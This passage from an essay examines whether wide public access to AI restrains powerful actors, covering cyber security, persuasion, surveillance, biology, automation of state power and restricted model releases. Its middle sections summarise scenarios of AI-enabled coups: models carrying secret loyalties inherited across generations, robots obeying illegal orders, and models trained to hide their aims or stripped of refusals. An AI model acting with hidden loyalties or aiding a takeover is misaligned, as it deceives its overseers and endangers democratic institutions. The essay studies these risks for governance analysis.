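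Defenders can also offset a large number of attacks by adding barriers. If each barrier independently stops nine attempts in ten, three more barriers cancel out a thousandfold increase in attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the relative speed of attackers and defenders matters much more than the number of attacks. If defenders become slightly slower at detecting intruders than intruders are at getting past each barrier, the risk of a breach rises as if attacks had increased exponentially. But defenders can slow intruders down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or locking accounts after failed attempts.

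### Choosing which technologies to speed up

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes deliberately shifting the balance towards defence. He calls his programme "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and differential, among other things. He wants people to speed up the kinds of technology that protect without putting anyone in charge, rather than speed up or slow down technology as a whole. The page for his talk *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) lists digital security, defence against disease, decentralised AI and better ways for the public to work out what is true.

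Buterin worries about concentrated power partly because a small lead in AI could grow. If every AI grows exponentially, he told 80,000 Hours, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth itself speeds up, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. A sudden leap could let whoever makes it first take over. The gap in power can widen even when the lag in months stays the same. If AI doubles in power every year, a leader six months ahead is 1.4 times as powerful as its follower. If the doubling time shrinks to three months, the same six-month lead makes it four times as powerful.

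In 2026 Vitalik Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the chip company Extropic, who writes online as "Beff Jezos". The notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describe Verdon's position, "e/acc", as pushing progress forward as fast as possible. Buterin wants to accelerate more carefully, to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. A central question was whether anyone can steer the acceleration.

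One difficulty for d/acc is that many tools serve both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI built for defence may also speed up attack, and that the effect on the balance between the two can be hard to predict. An AI that finds flaws for people to repair also finds them for people who will exploit them. d/acc is more promising for defences that are hard to use for attack, such as encryption, clean indoor air and software that programmers have mathematically proved to be free of certain errors.

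Buterin has also argued that a society can survive having some fields where attack is easier than defence, because other fields compensate. Cannons made castles useless, but they did not clearly make wars easier to win by attacking. This works only where one defence can replace another. A secure computer network does not protect anyone against an epidemic, so each field needs its own assessment.

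### Cyber security

If attackers and defenders have the same AI, defenders of widely used software probably gain in the long run. When someone fixes a flaw in a web browser, every user benefits, including a campaigner who owns no AI chips. A large company and thousands of volunteers may help secure her phone, so a hostile ministry has to outdo all of them to break into it.

A software fix protects people only if they install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that an open model can turn a published fix into a working attack before users receive the fix. A charity with an old server and no technical staff may never install it. The transition to widely available AI could therefore be dangerous for the organisations that a public check on misuse relies on, even if browsers end up more secure.

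Running more copies helps the attacker, though less than proportionally. In March 2026 AISI reported results for seven models on simulated attacks, including its 32-step attack on a company network. Letting each attempt use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved progress by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase added a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. A rich attacker can therefore complete more steps by paying for more tokens, without any extra skill. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how well the attacks would work on a defended network.

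A large attacker also gains by trying many targets at once. A government that wants to break into any one of a thousand opposition groups only has to breach the one with the weakest security. It can also keep secret any flaws it finds. Open models help most here when they let outsiders find and fix the same flaws.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that "offense-defense balance" can refer to the damage attacks do, how difficult they are, or how much each side spends. It suggests that finding ways to help defenders is more useful than declaring an overall winner. For people outside government, faster updates may well help more than a better model.

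### Persuasion

In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, reported that AI systems had out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This power does not depend much on having the largest model. In an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Each tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 percentage points to a model's effect on people's opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. After training to persuade, a small open model that fits on a single chip was about as persuasive as the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o then available.

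A campaign group can therefore have as good a persuader as a government, as premise 2 requires. It is less clear whether this protects anyone. Counter-argument is the closest thing to a way of blocking persuasion, and it can work. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If both sides train their AI to win, the public may hear persuasive but unreliable arguments from each.

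Running a thousand times as many copies of an AI gives much less of an advantage than it seems to, because people have only so much time to talk. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, but outside the laboratory an AI has to get people's attention before it can change their minds. The owner of a popular social network or chatbot already has that attention, and could make its model lean slightly in one direction in conversations that millions of people started for other reasons. A rival persuasive AI would be no use to a campaigner who has no audience. She would gain more from AI that helps outsiders test the popular chatbot for bias.

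### Surveillance

Having the same AI helps people least against surveillance. A model that recognises faces or reads messages is most useful to whoever has the cameras and the messages. People can also use it to watch officials, which takes fewer chips because there are fewer officials than citizens. For example, they could identify police officers by matching photographs of them with public pictures. This may deter some abuse, but it doesn't make citizens harder to watch.

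The main protection against surveillance is older technology, especially encryption. A ministry can't read an encrypted message however many copies of a model it runs. AI adds one real protection, since a person who runs an open model at home leaves no record of her questions with a company. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg also promises a private mode that would hide people's conversations with their AI even from Meta. But he asks AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which would be difficult if the companies can't read the conversations.

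A ministry needs only a few hundred chips to read a whole country's messages once a day, so a thousandfold advantage in computing power adds little beyond more frequent and more careful reading. The people it watches gain almost nothing from running more copies of the AI themselves, since they cannot hide by computing more.

### Biology

In biology, attackers may have the advantage even if everyone has the same AI. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped develop. In that case, having the more capable model would not protect defenders as it does in other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage, and adds that AI may increase it.

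Extra copies of a model also help defenders less against disease than in software. A company can repair a program and send out the new version within hours, but somebody has to test a vaccine on people, manufacture it and deliver it. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought their hopeful pattern unlikely to hold for missile defence, and the same doubt applies wherever one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe.

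The best direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience several weeks to attempt practical biology tasks that together represented work that could be misused. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

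The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial rules out a very large benefit from those models but is consistent with a moderate benefit or a small hindrance. It does not show how much models a year newer would help, or how much AI would help people with training.

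Zuckerberg recommends humility about this risk. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he would change strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. Waiting for such examples works badly if thousands of people have already downloaded the model's weights, because the company can no longer withdraw it.

The claim that wide access restrains the powerful also applies least to biology. Reading contracts, securing phones and arguing in public help people resist a ministry, but knowing how to handle dangerous organisms doesn't. Supporters of wide access could give up the most hazardous biological abilities in open models and lose very little of the public's check on the powerful.

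Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may be feasible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to do this by filtering the training data. Some attempts greatly reduced what models knew about hazardous biology. One method needed less than 1% of the compute used for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents. An attempt on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss failed. Knowledge of hacking is harder to remove this way because it is so close to the knowledge needed to defend a system.

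### What wide access costs

A company can withdraw or correct a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged some to harm themselves, then went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues add that users of an open model can switch off its filters and retrain it until it stops refusing, and that no one can monitor what they do with it. People have already shared thousands of text models altered in this way, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues also count the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open models, a benefit that comes from the same lack of central control as these risks.

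Altman's argument that most people are good is not very reassuring where a single attacker can do enormous damage. Suppose that one person in a million would kill thousands if it were easy. Among 100 million people with access, there would be 100 such people, and stopping 99% of them would still leave one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in 2019 as the "vulnerable world hypothesis". He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from common materials. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".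 There, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no institution can solve the worst problems of global coordination, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would act destructively.

Bostrom did not claim to have shown that the urn contains a black ball. If it does, his definition implies that the remedies are far more preventive policing and stronger global government. He discussed an extreme version of this policing, in which everyone wears a device that records them continuously and AI helps review the recordings. He acknowledged that this could make tyranny worse and harder to escape.

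Wide access could thus defeat its own purpose. If dangerous tools spread and someone uses them, frightened voters may accept surveillance they would otherwise reject, and whoever controls it can then use it on journalists. Barak's account of the McCarthy years suggests that fear may lead voters to accept it even without an attack. A government that wants surveillance regardless of the danger has a motive to exaggerate the danger.

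The strength of this feedback depends on what the government has to watch. Zuckerberg proposes controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials, because physical things are easier to regulate than knowledge. Inspecting a limited number of laboratories and suppliers intrudes far less on people than reading everyone's conversations with their AI, and gives a future government much less to abuse. Rapid vaccines and quick software updates have the same advantage because they make an attack less harmful without identifying anyone.

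### Compared with what was already available

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics of open models should focus on marginal risk, meaning the additional risk compared with existing technology and closed models, after allowing for existing defences. For example, a model that explains how to do something harmful adds little danger if a search engine already provides the same explanation. They reviewed research on misuse, including cyber attacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most of it had not measured marginal risk. They concluded that there was too little evidence to assess this risk, not that it was low.

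Krikorian (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei fears were never customers. Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, and the US government has little power over developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

He is right that an American ban would not recall any of these. But if the best closed model were the only one able to help them, some attackers would become customers of the company that runs it, and the company could then catch them. Closed access delays such people until open models catch up, which in hacking has recently taken about half a year. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems, so even a temporary delay has some value.

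As of 2026, the evidence that open models cause additional harm differs by field. For synthetic abuse images, the harm is well documented. In cyber security, it is now hard to dismiss because an open model can build working attacks cheaply, although closed models do this better and defenders use both. In biology, the one randomised trial found no clear benefit to beginners, but it tested models that are now more than a year old. The 2024 review covers models far weaker than today's.

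The method also becomes less reliable over time, because each release changes what counts as already available. If ten open models come out in succession, each making a dangerous task 20% easier than the one before, each looks like a small change, but together they make the task about six times easier. A regulator can avoid this by comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date as well as with the last release, and by asking whether defences have improved as much since that date.

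## Why rulers need cooperation, and what automation does to that need

Premise 4 is that people's refusal to cooperate still does the powerful some harm. The strength of this cooperation check depends on how many people a ruler needs and which of them could hurt him by refusing, resigning or leaking.

### What a ruler pays for support

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, sets out a well-known theory of how rulers depend on their supporters. It uses the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a leader needs to stay in office. The coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy, but only a few hundred officers, officials and relatives in a military dictatorship. A leader can reward it with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as clean water and honest courts. Which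 kind wins more support depends largely on the size of the coalition.

Suppose a ruler can either divide $50 million among the supporters he needs or spend it on a water system worth $200 to each citizen. If he needs only 100 generals, each can get $500,000 and will prefer the cash, but a million supporters would get only $50 each and prefer the water. With 250,000 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each. If he needs fewer than that, he does best to pay his supporters and ignore everyone else.

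AI could shrink the coalition by doing work that its members now do. A worker, such as a clerk in the land registry, belongs to the coalition only if he and others like him could help bring down the ruler by refusing to cooperate. Automating the presidential guard could therefore shrink the coalition much more than automating the land registry, which might change little.

### Leaks and refusals

People who work for a ruler can also expose him. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.004%. With ten people, it is about 90%.

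| People the plan needs | Chance that it stays secret |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 10 | 90% |

If software gradually replaced these people, automating the first 500 jobs would hardly help the plotters, but reducing the number of people they still needed from 100 to ten would help enormously. The check could therefore seem sound for most of the transition and then weaken quickly.

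The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which real conspirators don't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole group is so loyal that nobody would talk, and that otherwise each member has a 2% chance of talking. The average risk per person is still 1%, but 1,000 people would now keep the secret about half the time. Rulers can try to assemble a loyal group by recruiting from one family, region or party.

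One person can expose a plan by leaking it but can seldom stop it by refusing to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the example of the Saturday Night Massacre. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Their refusals still helped turn the public against Nixon, who soon had to accept a new prosecutor and resigned the following August. Refusal worked because people outside the government quickly heard about it and could act, as premise 1 requires.

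The need for cooperation was an unreliable check on power long before AI. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, but each may wait to see what the others do, as in Granovetter's model of crowds. A plotter also doesn't need every soldier. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. And in Iran in January 2026, the government didn't need robots to replace its security forces, because they kept shooting at protesters.

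### How AI could replace accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots. They say such AI is far beyond today's systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders think it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

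A leader might openly replace his staff with AI trained to obey him. The report calls this "singular loyalty", a term for how the system behaves when its user's orders conflict with the law. According to the report, such loyalty is unlikely by default, because people will press for systems that follow the law. But it also describes a scenario in which an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis. Their developers have trained them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. AI may also be easier to deceive than people. A soldier who hears that parliament has approved a state of emergency can phone a friend to check, whereas a robot may have only the information its commander gives it.

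The head of an AI company might instead build in a secret loyalty, so that the company's systems seem to serve the customer but really advance one person's aims. If AI develops its own successors, each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until an army deploys a system that has it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims. As of April 2025, however, Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover. Inserting it also took so much technical work that it would be very hard to do to a prominent model without anyone noticing. The need for people to do that work is a check inside the company, which would disappear if AI replaced them. Detection methods may improve, but outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

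Even if no government deploys AI in its army, a few people with exclusive access to much better AI could use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a takeover. According to the report, access is likely to narrow in two ways. Fewer companies will be able to afford frontier models, and within those companies executives may demand unrestricted versions while the researchers who now use the best models lose their jobs to AI. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. An open model four months behind the frontier would then lag by those three years' worth of progress. This estimate is a forecast about a situation nobody has yet observed.

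These dangers reinforce one another, as the report illustrates with a story set in 2030. The US government has merged frontier AI development into one project under an official named Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. An AI adviser that only he can use then suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty, so the army deploys drones and robots that have it. When the president tries to escalate a war, Reeves has the robots surround the White House. By then he has no human accomplices who could give him away.

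Coup plotters have to sound out officers one at a time, and each conversation could land them in prison. Forethought points out that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably tell which AI systems would support it. A plotter with his own copy of a system could give it the same order thousands of times in simulation and retrain it until it complied, but he would have to trust it to behave the same way during the actual coup. The hacking incidents of 2026 suggest that even developers cannot yet count on AI systems to obey as reliably as these scenarios assume.

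Wide access would help against some of these dangers more than others. The report argues that if everyone had the capabilities that help people seize power, a small group would struggle to take over a country because others could keep it in check. Developers with similar AI could also inspect one another's models for secret loyalties. But citizens running the same model on their laptops would pose little threat to a president whose robot army openly obeys him.

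### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Rulers could become less dependent on people even if no one plans it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive because they relied on the public for taxes, labour and military service. A state that needs skilled workers, for example, has a reason to build schools. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian governments, and Kulveit and colleagues count that investment among the forces that later made both countries democracies.

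They argue, as Ball does, that AI could let a government do without police officers, officials and taxes from workers. AI may also help the government stop protests before they grow. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need their own AI to understand them. Governments would have ordinary reasons for each step, such as lower costs, less corruption or fear of falling behind a rival state. Services might even improve while citizens lost influence.

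They argue that paying everyone an income from the profits of AI would prevent poverty but would not solve this problem. Citizens would depend on the state for that income, and the state would no longer need their cooperation.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare the danger to the "resource curse" of countries rich in oil or minerals. A government that lives on oil revenue gains little from educating its people, and often neglects them. Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace most workers to give governments and companies an even stronger incentive to neglect people, because oil states still need people to run the army and the bureaucracy. They suggest that one sign of the curse taking hold would be governments relying on taxes from AI companies and their corporate customers as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, which provides about 30% and 75% of their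 government revenue. In 2022, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Oil states have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because some rulers faced a threat of revolt and provided public services to placate the population. Norway used its oil to benefit its people because it already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it discovered the oil.

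People can have leverage over a government that doesn't need their taxes if they can threaten it or if strong institutions constrain it. Drago and Laine reply that AI would help a state detect a revolt early, that drones could help defeat it, and that a ruler who makes concessions can later withdraw them. They have more hope for democracies. Drago told the Limitless Podcast that the curse is a set of incentives and does not guarantee that the powerful will stop caring about ordinary people.

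People's leverage might also grow before it shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over tasks one after another. Wages rise at first, presumably because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If bargaining power followed the same path, people would seem to be in a strong position shortly before losing their leverage.

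### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on how AI helps a state control people comes from facial recognition, which is older than today's language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of these contracts were between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

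They compared each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, with itself over time. More unrest in one quarter was followed by more purchases in the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation, here about 18 events), purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

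Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that the weather helped to cause, much as the African phone study used lightning. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 random divisions was 0.24, so 0.20 to 0.25 is a safer estimate of the effect.

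When the weather favoured unrest, prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more AI had less unrest than others. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that police use of AI was responsible. Two years after their first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest, AI companies had produced about 49% more software, so the state's spending on control also improved the technology.

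Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people a state relies on for control. The technology probably also deterred protesters by making them easier to identify. But the state still needed desk staff and officers to make arrests, and the researchers did not test whether these people became less likely to refuse orders. They caution that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI. Their data rely on news reports, although they argue that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest.

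### How far automation has gone

The Chinese purchases and the fall in police hiring have been observed, while the AI-enabled coup, the state that no longer needs its citizens and the intelligence curse are forecasts. All three forecasts depend on AI that can do most of the work people do now.

By late 2026, automation had gone furthest in the companies that develop AI. Anthropic said in September that Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI said the same month that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Thousands of employees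 can therefore still notice and report what their company is doing, but this check is weakening in the companies where the secret loyalties described in the Forethought report would begin.

The wider economy shows, at most, early signs of AI replacing workers. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring beginners and then dismiss increasingly senior staff. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. This fits the first stage of the prediction but gives little indication of whether the later stages will follow.

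Governments still rely on people to fight, police and pay taxes. Armies have many drones, but people supply, launch and repair them, and no government is known to have replaced most of its soldiers or police with machines. Surveillance depends less on people, because AI running on a few hundred chips could already read a whole country's messages. Informants are therefore likely to lose their leverage over a ruler long before soldiers do.

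### Machines that refuse

If AI replaces officials and soldiers, developers could train it to refuse orders that some of those people would have refused. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, refuse to help with a coup and alert independent people when somebody asks for such help. For autonomous weapons, it suggests considering a ban on firing at the country's own citizens. It also suggests putting small groups of weapons under different officers, so that a general would still need other people's cooperation to command a large force.

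In one respect, machines could be a stronger check on a ruler than people are. A soldier may obey an illegal order because he expects everyone else to obey it. If a thousand robots run the same well-trained model, they could all refuse at once. But this uniformity also makes the check fragile, because retraining that one model changes every robot that runs it. To make a thousand officers obey, a ruler has to win over or replace many of them.

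Whether a model refuses therefore depends on who controls its training. Wide access to model weights can weaken refusal, because a ministry can retrain an open-weight model as easily as a criminal can. If the ministry has to rent a closed model, the company's rules still apply, and the model may refuse to draw up a list of dissidents. But then the few people who run the company hold the power to refuse, which thousands of officials used to share.

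Unlawful orders are also hard to define. Bork dismissed the Watergate prosecutor because he believed the president was entitled to order it, and a federal judge ruled the dismissal illegal the following month. An AI system trained to follow the law would have had to decide that night whether the order was lawful. A ruler with a compliant parliament can also change the law first, and a law-abiding AI system would then help him. Developers could train systems to refuse orders of doubtful legality, but such systems would be less useful for legitimate work, and governments would be less willing to buy them.

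### Whether owning AI restores the leverage

People can use their own AI to organise, but this does not restore the bargaining power they lose when automation replaces their work. Suppose a city's bus drivers want to strike against a mayor who has cancelled an election. AI could help them check the law, contact every depot and produce leaflets in a dozen languages in one afternoon. This is valuable as long as the city needs drivers. If the buses drive themselves, even a perfectly organised strike will not interrupt the service, and the mayor can ignore it.

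AI is more useful to ordinary people while rulers still need their cooperation. People who can still vote and withhold their work can use that leverage to win laws and institutions that will outlast it. Norway's experience with oil suggests that it matters to build institutions first, since Norway's were in place before the oil money arrived.

Owning the machines that produce the country's wealth would help more than having access to a model. If millions of people earned their living from AI hardware they owned, the government would still need their taxes, and they could resist together. But hardware is easier to seize than labour. A government that arrests a million striking nurses still goes without their work, but a few soldiers can occupy a data centre and keep it running.

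A ruler who doesn't need people's cooperation might still have to fear them, because AI might let a small group shut down a power grid or a payment system. Unlike a general strike, sabotage doesn't require the support of a large part of the population, so fanatics can use it as easily as democrats can. By the same secrecy calculation, if AI lets ten people do what used to take 1,000, their chance of keeping the plot secret rises from almost nothing to 90%, and the police can no longer count on an insider to warn them.

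## How access can be withheld, outrun or withdrawn

Premise 5 is that nobody can withhold people's access to AI, outrun it or withdraw it before the public has used it to keep the powerful in check. A newsroom with an excellent model could still fail to stop a ministry that has a better, secret one. The newsroom could also fail because AI improves faster than courts and newspapers can react, or because its supplier cuts off its access in the week before an election.

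### Models that outsiders cannot use

A developer can use its model before anyone else, so every model spends some time in internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that companies have growing reasons to prolong this period. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If a model can do their work, the company may gain more from having it improve its successor than from selling access to it, which would also let rivals learn from its answers. Stix and colleagues therefore expect a growing number of advanced systems to stay inside the company, possibly for as long as anyone uses them.

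The internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards than the public one and permission to do more on the company's own systems. Companies publish very little about their internal use of AI, so how common this is remains unclear. Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence on whether companies test internal versions less carefully than public ones.

This secrecy leads people to compare their own AI with the wrong model, the best public one, when the developer may already have a better one. Restricted release reveals part of the developer's lead, because the developer at least announces the model. Three leading companies released models this way in 2026:

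| Model | First outside users | Wider release | What the company still restricted when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | A group of technology companies, 7 April | Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, 9 June | Hacking functions and most biology research |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Selected organisations, 3 September | Planned for paying users within days | Advanced hacking functions |
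| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Vetted cyber security partners, 30 September | Paying customers, mid-October | All use by people who do not pay |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with a 244-page description of its abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first time the company had published such a document without selling the model. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (2026) notes that the members of its access programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple and Nvidia. Everyone outside the programme waited two months for Fable 5.

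By November 2026, Anthropic was selling one model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5.2, blocks high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research and passes those requests to older models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply for the other version, Mythos 5.2, through verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and the restricted one 75.3%. The public version is therefore almost as useful to a journalist sorting contracts, but much less useful to someone looking for security flaws.

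OpenAI has kept a similar division. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It planned to extend access within weeks to everyone approved for its programme for advanced security work, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (2026). Google was quicker, taking about two weeks to open Argon as a whole, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* (2026).

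### Safety and concentration in the same step

The developers argue for waiting because defenders need time. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programmer Simon Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Google's Tulsee Doshi gave the same reason for Argon, saying that a restricted start got a model trained for cyber defence to defenders as soon as possible.

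There is some evidence that this works. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws in the Firefox browser. This protects Firefox users whether or not they have access to Mythos.

The objection is that the same months give a few organisations an ability that nobody else can match. The vetting of these organisations is designed to exclude criminals, but a government's security agency would probably pass it. Digital Trends lists government work among the first uses of Argon. An agency that gets such a model early can either repair the flaws it finds or keep them secret and use them against its critics. Outsiders cannot see which it does.

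The developer also gets the benefits first. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* (2026) reports that Google said thousands of its employees were already using Argon on the day of the restricted launch. By then, copies of Argon had found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in the company's data centres. This was harmless, but it gave Google more hardware to use before its customers could try the model. Stix and colleagues worry that a company using AI internally for AI research could gain power undetected until it was strong enough to disrupt democratic government. Forethought's coup scenarios describe the same danger from exclusive access.

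In the three cases of 2026, the public waited between a few days and about two months for access to most of the models' capabilities. This is short compared with the time a newspaper investigation takes. But the cases include only models that companies chose to announce, so they cannot show how long a company would hide a model if it wanted to.

### How a fixed lag becomes a larger gap

A small lead grows when progress speeds up, as Buterin warned. If some measure of ability doubles at regular intervals, a follower is behind the leader by a factor of 2 to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time:

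| Lag | If AI doubles every four months | Every two months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (a good open model) | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 months (the same, if the developer first used its own model internally for six months) | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12 months (a model for a home computer) | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The first column is closest to recent experience. The research organisation METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, AISI and Anthropic estimated that such measures were doubling about every four months.

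Having an AI that can handle tasks 16 times as long doesn't make its user 16 times as powerful. If reading a set of contracts takes a person five hours, a model that can manage eight-hour tasks may do it about as well as one that can manage 128-hour tasks. But if breaking into a phone network would take a person 100 hours, the 128-hour model has a fair chance of succeeding and the eight-hour model has very little, so the difference could decide the contest. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, while a ministry's power depends partly on how many police officers and prison cells it has, and a better AI doesn't multiply those by 16.

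The lag might also shrink, because followers can use AI to speed up their own research. If the lag and the doubling time both fell from four months to two, the gap would still be a factor of 2. But some parts of the lag would probably not shrink. A company decides for itself how long to keep a model internal. And if the acceleration comes from a model that only the leader has, its followers will not speed up until they have something similar.

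The public's reaction time poses the same problem. If a lawsuit takes a year, AI will improve by a factor of 8 in that time if it doubles every four months, and by a factor of 4,096 if it doubles every month. By the time the judge rules on a surveillance system, the ministry may have replaced it several times.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Such a speed-up could change the course of events, because people would think no faster and many institutions have fixed schedules. The American drug regulator, for example, must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have delayed a Covid vaccine. Very fast technical progress would leave a newspaper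 or a court much less time to respond to each development, as if it could work only an hour or two a day.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The second and third columns of the table describe a world in which AI does much of the work of improving AI. The clearest sign of a move toward this is that Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

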